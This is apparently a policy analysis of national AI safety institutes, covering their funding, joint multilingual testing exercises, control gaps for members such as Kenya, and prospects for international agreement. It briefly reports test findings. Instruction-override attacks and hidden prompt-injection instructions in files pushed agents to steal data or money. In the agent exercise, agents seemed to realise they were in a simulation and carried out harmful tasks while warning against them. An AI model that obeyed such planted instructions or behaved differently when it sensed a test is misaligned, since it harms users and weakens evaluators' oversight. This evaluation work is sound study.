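The British institute also funds outside research. Its Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, when new partners brought the fund to £27 million. If the whole fund went to those 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000 each. Britain has paid only part of the £27 million, since partners contribute too. An earlier scheme made 20 awards of up to £200,000 for work on protecting society from AI risks. Beaumont writes that the institute's funding programmes drew thousands of proposals, which suggests that the field could use more money than it gets, though he doesn't say how many were good.

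It is too early to judge the alignment grants by their results, but they show that a government can support research on controlling AI without employing the researchers. A small country could join a fund like this for much less than the cost of an institute.

The institute's software has had a wider reach. In April 2024 the institute released Inspect, a free program for building and running tests of AI models. It has since added tools for containing AI agents, testing cyber skills and reading the records that agents leave. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and universities around the world use them. He gives no user numbers, but the tools are clearly useful to other testers, and anyone can check them because the code is public. Countries with no institute can use Inspect too. The software is close to a pure public good, and Britain paid for it without waiting for anyone to share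 the cost.

### Results from smaller budgets

The American centre is the best example of what a small budget can achieve, at least for the period when it published its work. It and the British institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. The British institute had eight times the money, so the joint tests don't show what $10 million would buy alone.

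Singapore and India have focused on work that large institutes are less likely to do, such as Singapore's exercise on cultural stereotypes and India's projects on bias and privacy. These are sensible uses of modest sums, but a government cannot learn from them whether an unreleased model can help somebody attack a power grid.

Budgets explain only part of the difference. The British institute started first, recruited well-known scientists early and is in the same city as Google DeepMind's headquarters, so a country that spent the same £60 million a year would not necessarily get the same results. Canada had money before it had a working institute, and the EU's AI Office struggled to fill senior posts in its first months. The American centre has respected staff and the prospect of a good legal mandate, but it has told the public little since it stopped publishing.

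### Access by consent

Nearly all the tests of closed models described here happened because a company agreed to them. The British institute calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". The government has also signed memorandums of understanding that commit Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Canadian company Cohere to work with the institute. These memorandums are statements of intent, and a company that broke one would be more likely to face embarrassment than a fine.

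American arrangements are no more binding. Under Biden, leading companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with the new institute. In September 2026 President Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. The EU can legally enforce its requests, but it has only just begun to apply its rules for general-purpose models.

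Voluntary cooperation has given the British institute more access than a law might have, because a developer under legal compulsion might hand over only what the statute required. As a trusted partner, the institute can have a model's filters switched off, and in 2026 it began testing the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own AI systems.

Yet the institute needs developers' consent to test their models, which gives it a reason not to offend them. Beaumont writes that developers keep working with the institute because its evaluations are rigorous. They might also do so because the tests are free and the results don't bind them. The institute's conduct in 2026 is some evidence that it will publish findings developers dislike. It published its account of the July incident a week after discovering it, named both companies' models, and later reported the poor result for GPT-6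 Astra. Anthropic responded with its own investigation and kept working with the institute. But outsiders can't see any results the institute chose not to publish, or know how it would behave if a company threatened to withdraw.

Researchers need a company's agreement to work on its models, except for those that anyone can download. The institute's work on these open models needed skilled staff and computing power, and a well-funded group anywhere could have done it.

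### Work that required a government

A university or company could have done some of the institute's work equally well. The table gives a judgement of who else could have produced the main results.

| Result | Could someone else have produced it? |
|---|---|
| Tests that use secret knowledge about weapons or infrastructure | Hardly, except with government help |
| Exercises and briefings for security agencies | Hardly, for the same reason |
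| Comparisons of several companies' closed models over two years | Yes, if the companies trusted an independent tester as much |
| The discovery and investigation of the July 2026 behaviour | Yes, though a developer might have published less |
| Tests of models that anyone can download | Yes |
| Inspect and the other tools | Yes, with steady funding |
| Research grants | Yes, a foundation could fund them |
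| The study of AI persuasion in *Science* | Yes |

The persuasion study is the clearest example of work that universities could have done. Its more than 76,000 participants made it expensive, but psychologists regularly run large experiments and don't need government permission to do so. The institute worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study how a few corrupted documents can spoil a model's training. Anthropic could have led that study alone, though it might have had less reason to, since the results show how to damage a product like its own.

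The case for having a government institute compare models across companies is less clear-cut. Developers can't easily test their rivals' unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have evaluated each other's models, but only ones that were already public. Universities seldom get access before release either. METR and similar non-profits sometimes do, so a government is not strictly necessary, but a non-profit that relies on donors may find it harder to employ 100 technical staff for years. The British institute's advantage comes from secure funding and a reputation for discretion as much as from being part of the state.

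Only the institute's work with secret information clearly needed a government, and the public knows least about that work. The institute ran exercises with national security partners to prepare officials for new AI abilities, and it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on using AI for defence. If the exercises have shortened the time British officials would need to recognise an incident like the Medicare breach, they may have been worth more to Britain than anything the institute has published, but nobody outside the government can check. A foreign ministry that read all the institute's reports would still have to run its own exercises.

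## Whether national institutes repeat or divide the work

Critics suspect that national AI safety institutes spend public money repeating each other's tests. The best public evidence comes from three joint testing exercises that the Network held between November 2024 and July 2025, because their reports show which institute did what. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise in the public record as of October 2026.

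### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They used three public benchmarks: school maths problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and a test of the model's abilities in fourteen languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy for current models, but they mainly wanted to see what happens when separate institutes run the same test.

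On the maths test, the model scored 96.4% in the American team's run, 94.8% in the British team's and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's, although the American and Singaporean teams had shown it the same eight worked examples. The three teams then shared their code and the model's answers. They traced the gap to differences in how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and in how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Once they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

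If Singapore had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt a score of 89.9%. The mistake made the model look less capable than it was. In a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the same mistake would make the model look safer than it is.

The reading scores differed even more, from 73.3% in Britain to 77.5% in Singapore and 82.7% in the United States, but nobody had made a mistake. The American team had spent extra time improving its instructions and told the model to reason step by step. A published score therefore means little unless the testers also say how hard they tried to raise it. One institute could have learned this by trying several sets of instructions.

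Only the Americans ran the language test. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the team had given it worked examples in English whatever language the question was in. Members concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

Running an easy maths test three times was a waste of effort as a way to measure Llama, but it also checked the institutes' own methods with little work and uncovered an error.

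### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, in February 2025, divided the work by language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy, theft of intellectual property and jailbreaks. A full set had 699 prompts, and the members translated more than 6,000 in all.

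Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model then labelled each answer acceptable or unacceptable, and so did people who knew the language. An acceptable answer was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. Where the third model and the person disagreed, the person's label counted.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Answers in other languages tended to be slightly worse than in English, but no language fell more than about 10–15% below English. Protection against intellectual property theft was the strongest in most languages. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

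The exception was privacy, where English did worse than the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

These figures come from a single run in each language. The team had first repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough. By a rough calculation, for a score near 85% on 699 prompts, chance in the choice of prompts would usually move the score by less than three percentage points either way, so a gap of 10 or 15 points is probably real. On the 148 privacy prompts alone, chance could move a score by almost six points, so the smaller of the two privacy gaps may be partly due to chance. Most languages also had few human reviewers, and some had only part of the prompts.

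The automated judge's headline figures overstate its reliability. It disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common cause was that the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the warning. Some other disagreements were harmless. In French, for example, the judge and the reviewers agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, and differed more often on whether it counted as a refusal.

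The Japanese institute's detailed count is more worrying. On one set of 400 prompts, people found 81 unacceptable answers from one model and 30 from the other, and the judge passed 59 of those 111. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. The Japanese team thought this made the judge promising as a screening tool, but a safety screen should miss very little, even if that means some false alarms. The Kenyan team found errors in both directions in Kiswahili. For example, the judge recorded no refusal for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi...", meaning "Sorry, I can't".

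An institute working only in its own language would have missed much of this. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, noticed that one prompt about breaching the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. The Japanese team found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team found a similar weakness. Of 127 such attacks whose outcome differed between Korean and English because the model answered differently, 98 succeeded only in Korean. Similar results from two teams working on different languages are harder for a developer to dismiss as a quirk of translation than a result from one team.

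The institutes repeated little of each other's work in a joint testing exercise. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin to check whether a slightly different computing setup would change the results. In a separate cybersecurity part, the UK ran the tests, France supplied a dataset and Japan compared results in Japanese and English, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*. The exercise used more than 130,000 prompts and 40 tasks for AI agents, according to Japan AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

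### Agents that commit fraud, leak data or hack

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which can do harm directly instead of only describing it. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Network's largest so far. Nine members took part, all except the United States. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK the part on cybersecurity.

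In Singapore's part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent user asked the model to read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but risky, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

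The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates are much lower than in the earlier exercise, but an agent could fail without doing harm, by refusing an innocent request or being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed for technical reasons. The French team concluded that an overall pass rate is very hard to interpret, and wanted a separate rate for each type of task.

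The Canadian team made perhaps the most useful discovery. On scores alone, the smaller model seemed safer in Farsi than in English because it leaked sensitive information less often. But when the team examined the agents' steps, it found that the models often failed to carry out harmful instructions in Farsi because they were worse at using the tools. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

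Judging agents was harder than judging conversations. One automated judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation, and agents sometimes did the harmful task while warning against such behaviour in the real world. A July 2026 cyber test by the British institute later revealed a far more serious version of this.

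Only the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran tests for the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They tested two downloadable models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each puzzle. Each member varied different settings, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made little difference. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), brought almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the British institute has since found that newer models do benefit from more computing time.

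The testers also found faults in the puzzles' software, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. Those faults may have made the models look weaker than they were. A well-staffed institute could have found all of this alone, so the main benefit of sharing the cybersecurity work was speed.

Sharing the work didn't ensure that anyone checked it. Seah and colleagues write in their detailed analysis that making the output more random hurt Model E and didn't affect Model F, but they write the reverse in their list of key findings.

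The members learned from one exercise to the next. After the Japanese team pointed out that reviewers in the second exercise could see the automated judge's verdicts, the organisers of the third kept those verdicts off the main labelling sheet and used two judges instead of one. Vij and colleagues had also recommended several runs in every language, but the tests on fraud and leaks again relied on a single run. Singapore has since followed up on a gap the exercise revealed by running more realistic tests of how agents leak data during routine work (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*).

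### Who controlled the tests

Dividing the work can save money and still leave some members dependent on others. Adan and colleagues examine this with a framework that has four dimensions:

- **Power** covers two kinds of control. One is over the design of an evaluation, including what counts as harm and how to score it. The other is over its infrastructure, meaning the computing power, data, money and access to models.
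- **Access** is about the terms on which evaluators can use that infrastructure, and for how long.
- **Adequacy** is about whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform.
- **Independence** is about whether evaluators can choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and keep going without somebody else's approval.

The framework was first applied to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, selected from more than 200 sources. Two of these projects are Kenya's roles in the Network's exercises.

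| Who had control | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design | 4 | Hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that researchers in Barcelona designed and ran |
| Africans controlled the design but not the infrastructure | 5 | The research community Masakhane wrote a benchmark in six African languages and tested it with free credits from OpenAI |
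| Africans controlled the design and at least part of the infrastructure | 3 | Sunbird AI in Uganda ran its own study of speech recognition with a foundation's grant |

Only two projects, Sunbird's and a study of emotion in tweets by South African universities, reached a high level of independence. In both, Africans controlled the design and the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues admit that the link between control and independence is partly a matter of definition, because they count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The link also depends on their treating a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's free credits as only partly so, although grants also end.

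Expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on powerful chips, and the Barcelona team needed only one consumer graphics card. The African hospitals in that study lacked the specialists and the authority to do the analysis.

Adan and colleagues then looked at all ten members of the Network to see whether the pattern was limited to Africa. The table counts the exercises in which each member had the role shown. The report on the first exercise lists only its three leaders, so the other members' counts cover at most two exercises.

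| Member | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The members that led an exercise also ran the models in it. Kenya labelled and analysed answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise. In the third, it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, such as phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. France was the only other non-leading member to add tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and no document shows Kenya running a model.

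Adan and colleagues call this a control gap because Kenya took part in an evaluation without authority over its aims, methods, publication or continuation. Giving Kenya more money or computing power would close a capacity gap, but a control gap could remain because the donor or the lead institute might still decide what to test. Canada's place at the bottom of the table suggests that national wealth is not the whole explanation.

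### Whether Kenya lost anything

The published documents may understate what Kenya did. Adan and colleagues stress that reports may omit roles that participants played and may describe the leaders' work more fully. Official accounts also disagree about who led. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader of the third exercise alongside Singapore and the UK, whereas Seah and colleagues name only Singapore and the UK as leaders of its two parts. Documents that differ about a leader could easily omit some of Kenya's test runs. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the participants, which should establish what Kenya did more reliably than the reports can.

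Kenya may also have chosen its role. Each report lists four Kenyan authors, compared with twelve Singaporeans, and a team of four might sensibly spend its time on Kiswahili and local scams, which nobody else in the Network could cover as well. Having one institute run all the tests also makes the results easier to compare. In the first exercise, three capable teams got different maths scores partly because of their software. If nine institutes had each tested their own language in the second exercise, nobody could have told whether performance was really worse in Korean or the Korean team had set a different limit.

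Kenya could probably repeat the second exercise without anyone's permission, because the prompts and Singapore's testing platform are public and anyone can download the two models. Adan and colleagues found no record of a Kenyan right to repeat the test, but open material doesn't require one. A model of Gemma's size would take perhaps a few hours to answer the 699 prompts on one or two powerful chips. Repeating the third exercise would depend on a company's terms, because one of the two agents was a closed model.

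They also point out that the automated judges worked worst for languages whose speakers had the least say over them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Singapore, which had the most control of any member, analysed the Hindi results itself, and the judges did badly there too. A shortage of good training data in those languages is a more likely cause. Kenya's limited role was still a useful check, since its labelling helped to reveal the problem.

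Dividing the work hurts a country that wants to test something the leading countries don't. If Kenyan officials worried about an AI system that approves mobile loans, they could not put it on the Network's agenda by themselves. Singapore could also stop running the tests. Adan and colleagues suggest that every participant should lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring, and have direct access to the models under written terms that last several years. They also want participants to be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools and data they helped build. Continued use of the tools and data would cost almost nothing and would help Kenya more than another credit in a joint report.

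African testers have alternatives to the Network. GSMA, which represents mobile phone operators, supported a competition in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks in African languages on AI models. The organisers kept 4,216 that they could verify and repeat (GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*). This set probably overlaps little with the Network's Kiswahili prompts, which were mostly translated from English.

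### What institutes can tell each other

Institutes can avoid repeating work only if they know what the others are doing. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorts information by whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help somebody misuse AI or build a more capable system.

| Advice to the British and American institutes | Examples |
|---|---|
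| Share with the whole Network | Testing software, standards for evaluations, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Unfinished research, detailed test methods, forecasts, results for models that are already on sale |
| Keep back, or share only with close allies | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, model weights, reports of cyberattacks on developers |

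Sharing unfinished research and detailed methods would probably prevent more duplication than sharing software such as Inspect, because institutes could see what others were already working on before starting the same work. But a method for extracting dangerous knowledge from a model can also help a criminal, and Thurnherr's framework leaves each government to decide such cases.

In July 2026 the Canadian institute proposed a publication rule that the UK AI Security Institute summarises as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold the details of jailbreaks and any questions about weapons or cyberattacks. This would keep dangerous material private and protect the test, since a good score would mean nothing if the developer had trained the model on the questions. Other institutes would know that the test exists but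 could not run it, so they might have to duplicate some of the work by writing their own versions.

Companies can also make it harder for institutes to share their work. Thurnherr warns that developers may withhold information from an institute that passes it on too freely, and outsiders can't easily tell what the agreements between developers and institutes allow. Adan and colleagues found that none of the commercial programmes that gave African researchers free access discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A small institute might finish a test before learning that it can't share the result.

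These obstacles also limit what the joint exercises can show about duplication. Anyone could download most of the models tested in them, so the members had few secrets to protect. The tests that matter most for public safety take place before a model's release, when an institute may have no way of knowing that two others have already done the same work. A shared register of tests could help, even if it listed only the model, the type of risk and the general method, and only after the model's release.

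### Measuring duplication

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the institutes' work is wasteful duplication. Adan and colleagues counted roles, not hours or costs. The exercises after the first involved little plain repetition, but members had planned them together, so any unplanned repetition would be more likely to occur in the institutes' separate programmes.

Repeating a test can be worthwhile, as the maths scores showed, and Thurnherr warns that too much coordination could produce a "monoculture" of methods. Repetition is wasteful when the second result could not have changed anybody's decision and the staff had more useful work to do. France's institute recommends deciding before any test who will use the result and which findings would change what they do next. If institutes recorded their answers, auditors could later count how often a repeated test had changed a decision.

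Institutes could also compare the flaws they find to estimate how many a model has, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one institute finds 40 flaws in a model, another finds 30, and 20 of them are the same. If the two searched independently, the model has roughly 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 flaws. Together they have found 50, including ten that only the second institute found. If 28 of the flaws were the same, the estimate would fall to about 43, and the second institute's work would look like waste because it would have added only two.

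It could also mean that both used the same methods and missed the same flaws, in which case the true total would be higher than 43. A third team with a different approach could find out which explanation was right. The Network could try this on an older downloadable model without needing any company's consent or putting secrets at risk. Each member would need to record only what it found and the hours it spent.

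## Whether national programmes help or hinder international agreement

Some people think national AI safety programmes prepare governments for a treaty on AI, while others think they make one less likely. When the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes gave one model the same maths test, they had to share their code before their scores matched. Governments that want a treaty have the harder task of also agreeing on what score is good enough and what happens to a developer whose model fails.

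### Two opposing claims

One argument against separate programmes is that they make compliance more expensive. If a dozen governments write their own tests and rules, a developer has to satisfy all of them or stay out of some countries. CEPA calls the current mix of American, European, Japanese and UN initiatives a "cacophony" and expects companies to face overlapping and confusing standards. Developers might also move to whichever country has the least demanding rules, which gives every government a reason to relax its own. A government that has opened an institute can tell voters it is dealing with AI, so it may feel less pressure to negotiate with other governments.

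The opposite argument is that national expertise has to come before international agreement, because governments can agree only on what their own experts can check. Suppose two rival governments were negotiating a ban on releasing models that help people make biological weapons. Each would need experts who could define what counts as help, test models for it and judge whether the other side's results were believable. A government without such experts would have to trust its rival or the AI companies, and might prefer not to sign.

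National programmes could both help and hinder international agreement, because testing and lawmaking are separate work. Ten institutes could agree on how to run a test while their countries' parliaments passed incompatible laws.

### The July 2026 guidance on testing

*Best Practice*, from July 2026, is the most detailed text that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have agreed on. It is for outside testers who use existing automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, grades the answers.

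It settles much of the method for testing. Before they start, testers should decide why they are running a test and define what it measures. They should compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, run several trials, report how uncertain the results are and keep full logs. They should also record whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

Testers who want to see the most a model can do will adjust their instructions until it does well. If they then report its score on the same questions, the score will be too high, because they have fitted the instructions to those questions. The guidance describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work, and suggests using three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for adjusting the instructions, and 20–30% for the final score. A tester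 with 200 questions would have about 50 for the final score. If the model got 80% of those right, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way, so a small test can avoid the mistake and still fail to distinguish between two good models.

The guidance leaves out attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model makes a person better at a task. It also doesn't cover how to write a new test or interpret the results. The Network may cover some of these subjects later, but a treaty on dangerous AI would need most of them. With this guidance, the British and Kenyan institutes could get comparable scores for the same model, but they would still have no agreed way to decide whether the score was bad enough to stop a release.

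Some questions about automated tests are also open. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists several, including what testers with limited resources should do first, how much of a method they should publish, and how they should test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. The July guidance still doesn't answer the first question or settle whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. Small institutes need those answers most because they can't afford the full versions.

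The guidance is voluntary, but the law of one of the Network's ten members, the EU, could give some of it practical force. According to a footnote, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer that followed the Network's method would find it easier to show that its tests met that standard.

The guidance also offers some support for the claim that national expertise comes before international agreement. It draws heavily on a draft by NIST, the American standards agency, and recommends Inspect and Moonshot, testing programs from Britain and Singapore. The ten members had something to agree on because three of them had already done much of the work. This is weaker evidence that all ten needed an institute, and weaker still that all 193 members of the UN do.

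### The Network's change of name

When the Network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, it said it had "re-focused" on the science behind evaluations to build trust and support the adoption of AI.

The American government is blunter about its own purpose. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST says the American centre takes part in the Network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests there.

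It is hard to say whether the new name brought a retreat from safety. The Network's joint tests in 2025 covered safeguards, fraud and hacking, whereas the 2026 guidance is mostly about measuring what models can do. However, the last known joint test took place five months before the renaming, and the stated reason for the guidance's narrow scope is that new testers usually start with automated evaluations.

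The change may have made agreement easier among the ten members. An American administration that dislikes talk of AI safety can still support better measurement, and its officials helped write the guidance. But agreement with countries outside the group may have become harder. A treaty on frontier models would be of little use without China, which is not a member and is unlikely to join a group that the United States uses to "counter authoritarian influence".

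### Conflicting rules and the laxest country

Outright contradictions between countries' AI rules are hard to find. A developer can handle most of the differences by meeting the stricter rule. For example, a company that prepares for the EU's lower threshold for extra duties will already be prepared when it reaches South Korea's higher one.

Differences in incident reporting are more of a nuisance. California's law covers four categories of risk, while the EU has its own duty to report serious incidents. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in which experts worried that different methods would make the reports impossible to compare. If one regulator counted near misses and another didn't, their figures wouldn't show where AI was causing more trouble. New York and California have coordinated their definitions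 of an AI incident, so separate regulators can align their rules without a treaty, though this is easier for two states in one country.

American export controls could conflict with EU law. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models in June 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, thought it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. EU regulators can now legally demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If Washington issued a similar order during an evaluation, the developer could not comply with both the order and the EU's demand, and would probably have to withdraw the model from Europe.

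Even a single government can create overlapping checks, so having fewer national programmes would not necessarily reduce overlap. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the Treasury and two security agencies manage the government's early access to new models, which can last up to 30 days. NIST's testing centre has separate agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect.

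Some evidence supports the fear that countries will compete to have the weakest rules. The EU's representative warned the UN in July against a "race to the bottom", but the EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses by 16 months. Competition with the United States may be one reason. The delay is not a general retreat, since the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August.

There is little sign, however, of frontier developers moving to countries with lax rules. They need huge data centres, and the UN's scientific panel on AI reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. So for now, the competition that matters most is between the United States and China. Closing Canada's institute would not slow it, and an institute without regulatory powers has no rules to relax.

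### Mutual recognition in aviation

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's certificate as if it had issued the certificate itself. No government appears to have formally agreed to do this with tests of frontier models. The closest arrangement is joint testing, in which the British and American institutes both do the work.

Aviation has had mutual recognition for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's certificates that an aircraft is fit to fly if the certificates meet international minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets those standards.

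Only a few authorities certify new designs of large airliners, but almost every country has an aviation authority that licenses pilots and oversees airlines. The difference is like that between a full AI safety research programme and a small expert unit, and aviation needs both kinds of authority. In March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed, the second in less than five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The American regulator, which had certified the design, grounded it a day later. Passengers outside the United States were safer because other authorities could decide for themselves.

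The comparison with AI fails in several ways. An airliner's design stays much the same for years, while an AI developer may replace its best model within months. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft, but most AI safety institutes can't stop a release. Aircraft makers have to show regulators their test data before they can sell an aircraft. In AI, private companies control most of the data on what models can do and how they fail, as Chatham House (2026) notes in a paper on global AI governance. The paper urges developers to build trusted channels for sharing this data with governments.

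Governments also have a stronger incentive to join the aviation system, because airlines need certificates that other countries accept to fly abroad, while an AI model can reach users in most countries over the internet without one. Mutual recognition of AI tests would probably require a large market, such as the EU, to first make passing an accepted test a condition of sale.

### The summits of 2026

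The *International AI Safety Report* is one piece of international agreement on AI, and a British ministry provided the staff support for it, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). Both the United States and China had representatives on the report's advisory panel. Governments have found it much harder to agree on what to do about the risks, despite a year of frequent meetings.

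| Meeting in 2026 | Who took part or signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, June | The G7's leaders, with heads of AI companies as guests | Nine declarations, including one on protecting children online |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, June | The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement | Support for a "pro-growth" approach to AI, and ten new partners for a group that secures supply chains |
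| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July | All 193 UN members | Discussion, with a second session due in New York in May 2027 |
| World AI Conference, Shanghai, July | 29 countries signed an agreement | A plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai |
| G20 technology meeting, Chapel Hill, September | All G20 members | The "Carolina Principles", which are not binding |

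The UN has done most to include countries without national programmes. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In its first report, the panel warns that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. CEPA is therefore probably wrong to include the panel among the bodies that issue competing standards.

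Before the Geneva meeting, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This fits the argument that countries need expertise before they can agree on rules, since many governments evidently feel they lack it. But by "capacity" they may mean computing power and skills for using AI more than experts who can test it. The Dialogue may also end before greater capacity can lead to agreement, because its mandate covers only one more session.

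The Shanghai and Washington groups have different members and aims. Speakers in the experts' discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Chinese-led organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more about appearances than commitments. Several also questioned what Pax Silica offered. Many of its signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models. Vivek Chilukuri, of the Center for a New American Security, thinks that competition from Chinese models has made Washington keener to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem" (Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026)).

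Some experts feared that the two groups would reinforce the idea of a world in two camps, and that China and the United States might adopt different standards for AI agents. National safety programmes did not cause this rivalry, and small ones can't end it, but they might help a little. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA he could imagine China receiving warnings about a catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Such a warning is much easier to believe if the country receiving it has people who can check it.

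The United States and China can also agree on texts that require little of them. China, Russia and the EU all backed the American-led Carolina Principles, which favour existing regulators over new ones and rules about demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The EU did so with its AI Act already in force. The principles allow countries to have safety institutes, since most institutes aren't regulators. But institutes exist largely to find dangers before anyone gets hurt, and a government that took the principles literally would struggle to act on what its institute found. The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* argues that such wording affects what national regulators think they are allowed to do. International agreement can therefore weaken national programmes, which neither side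 of the debate says much about.

### The White House accord

The United States has meanwhile made its own arrangements with the companies, which signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

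If the audits are rigorous, they could make models safer for users everywhere. But the accord is between companies and one government, and it gives other countries no obvious way to see what the auditors find. A foreign ministry with a few experts could at least assess the minimum standards and ask the companies about them.

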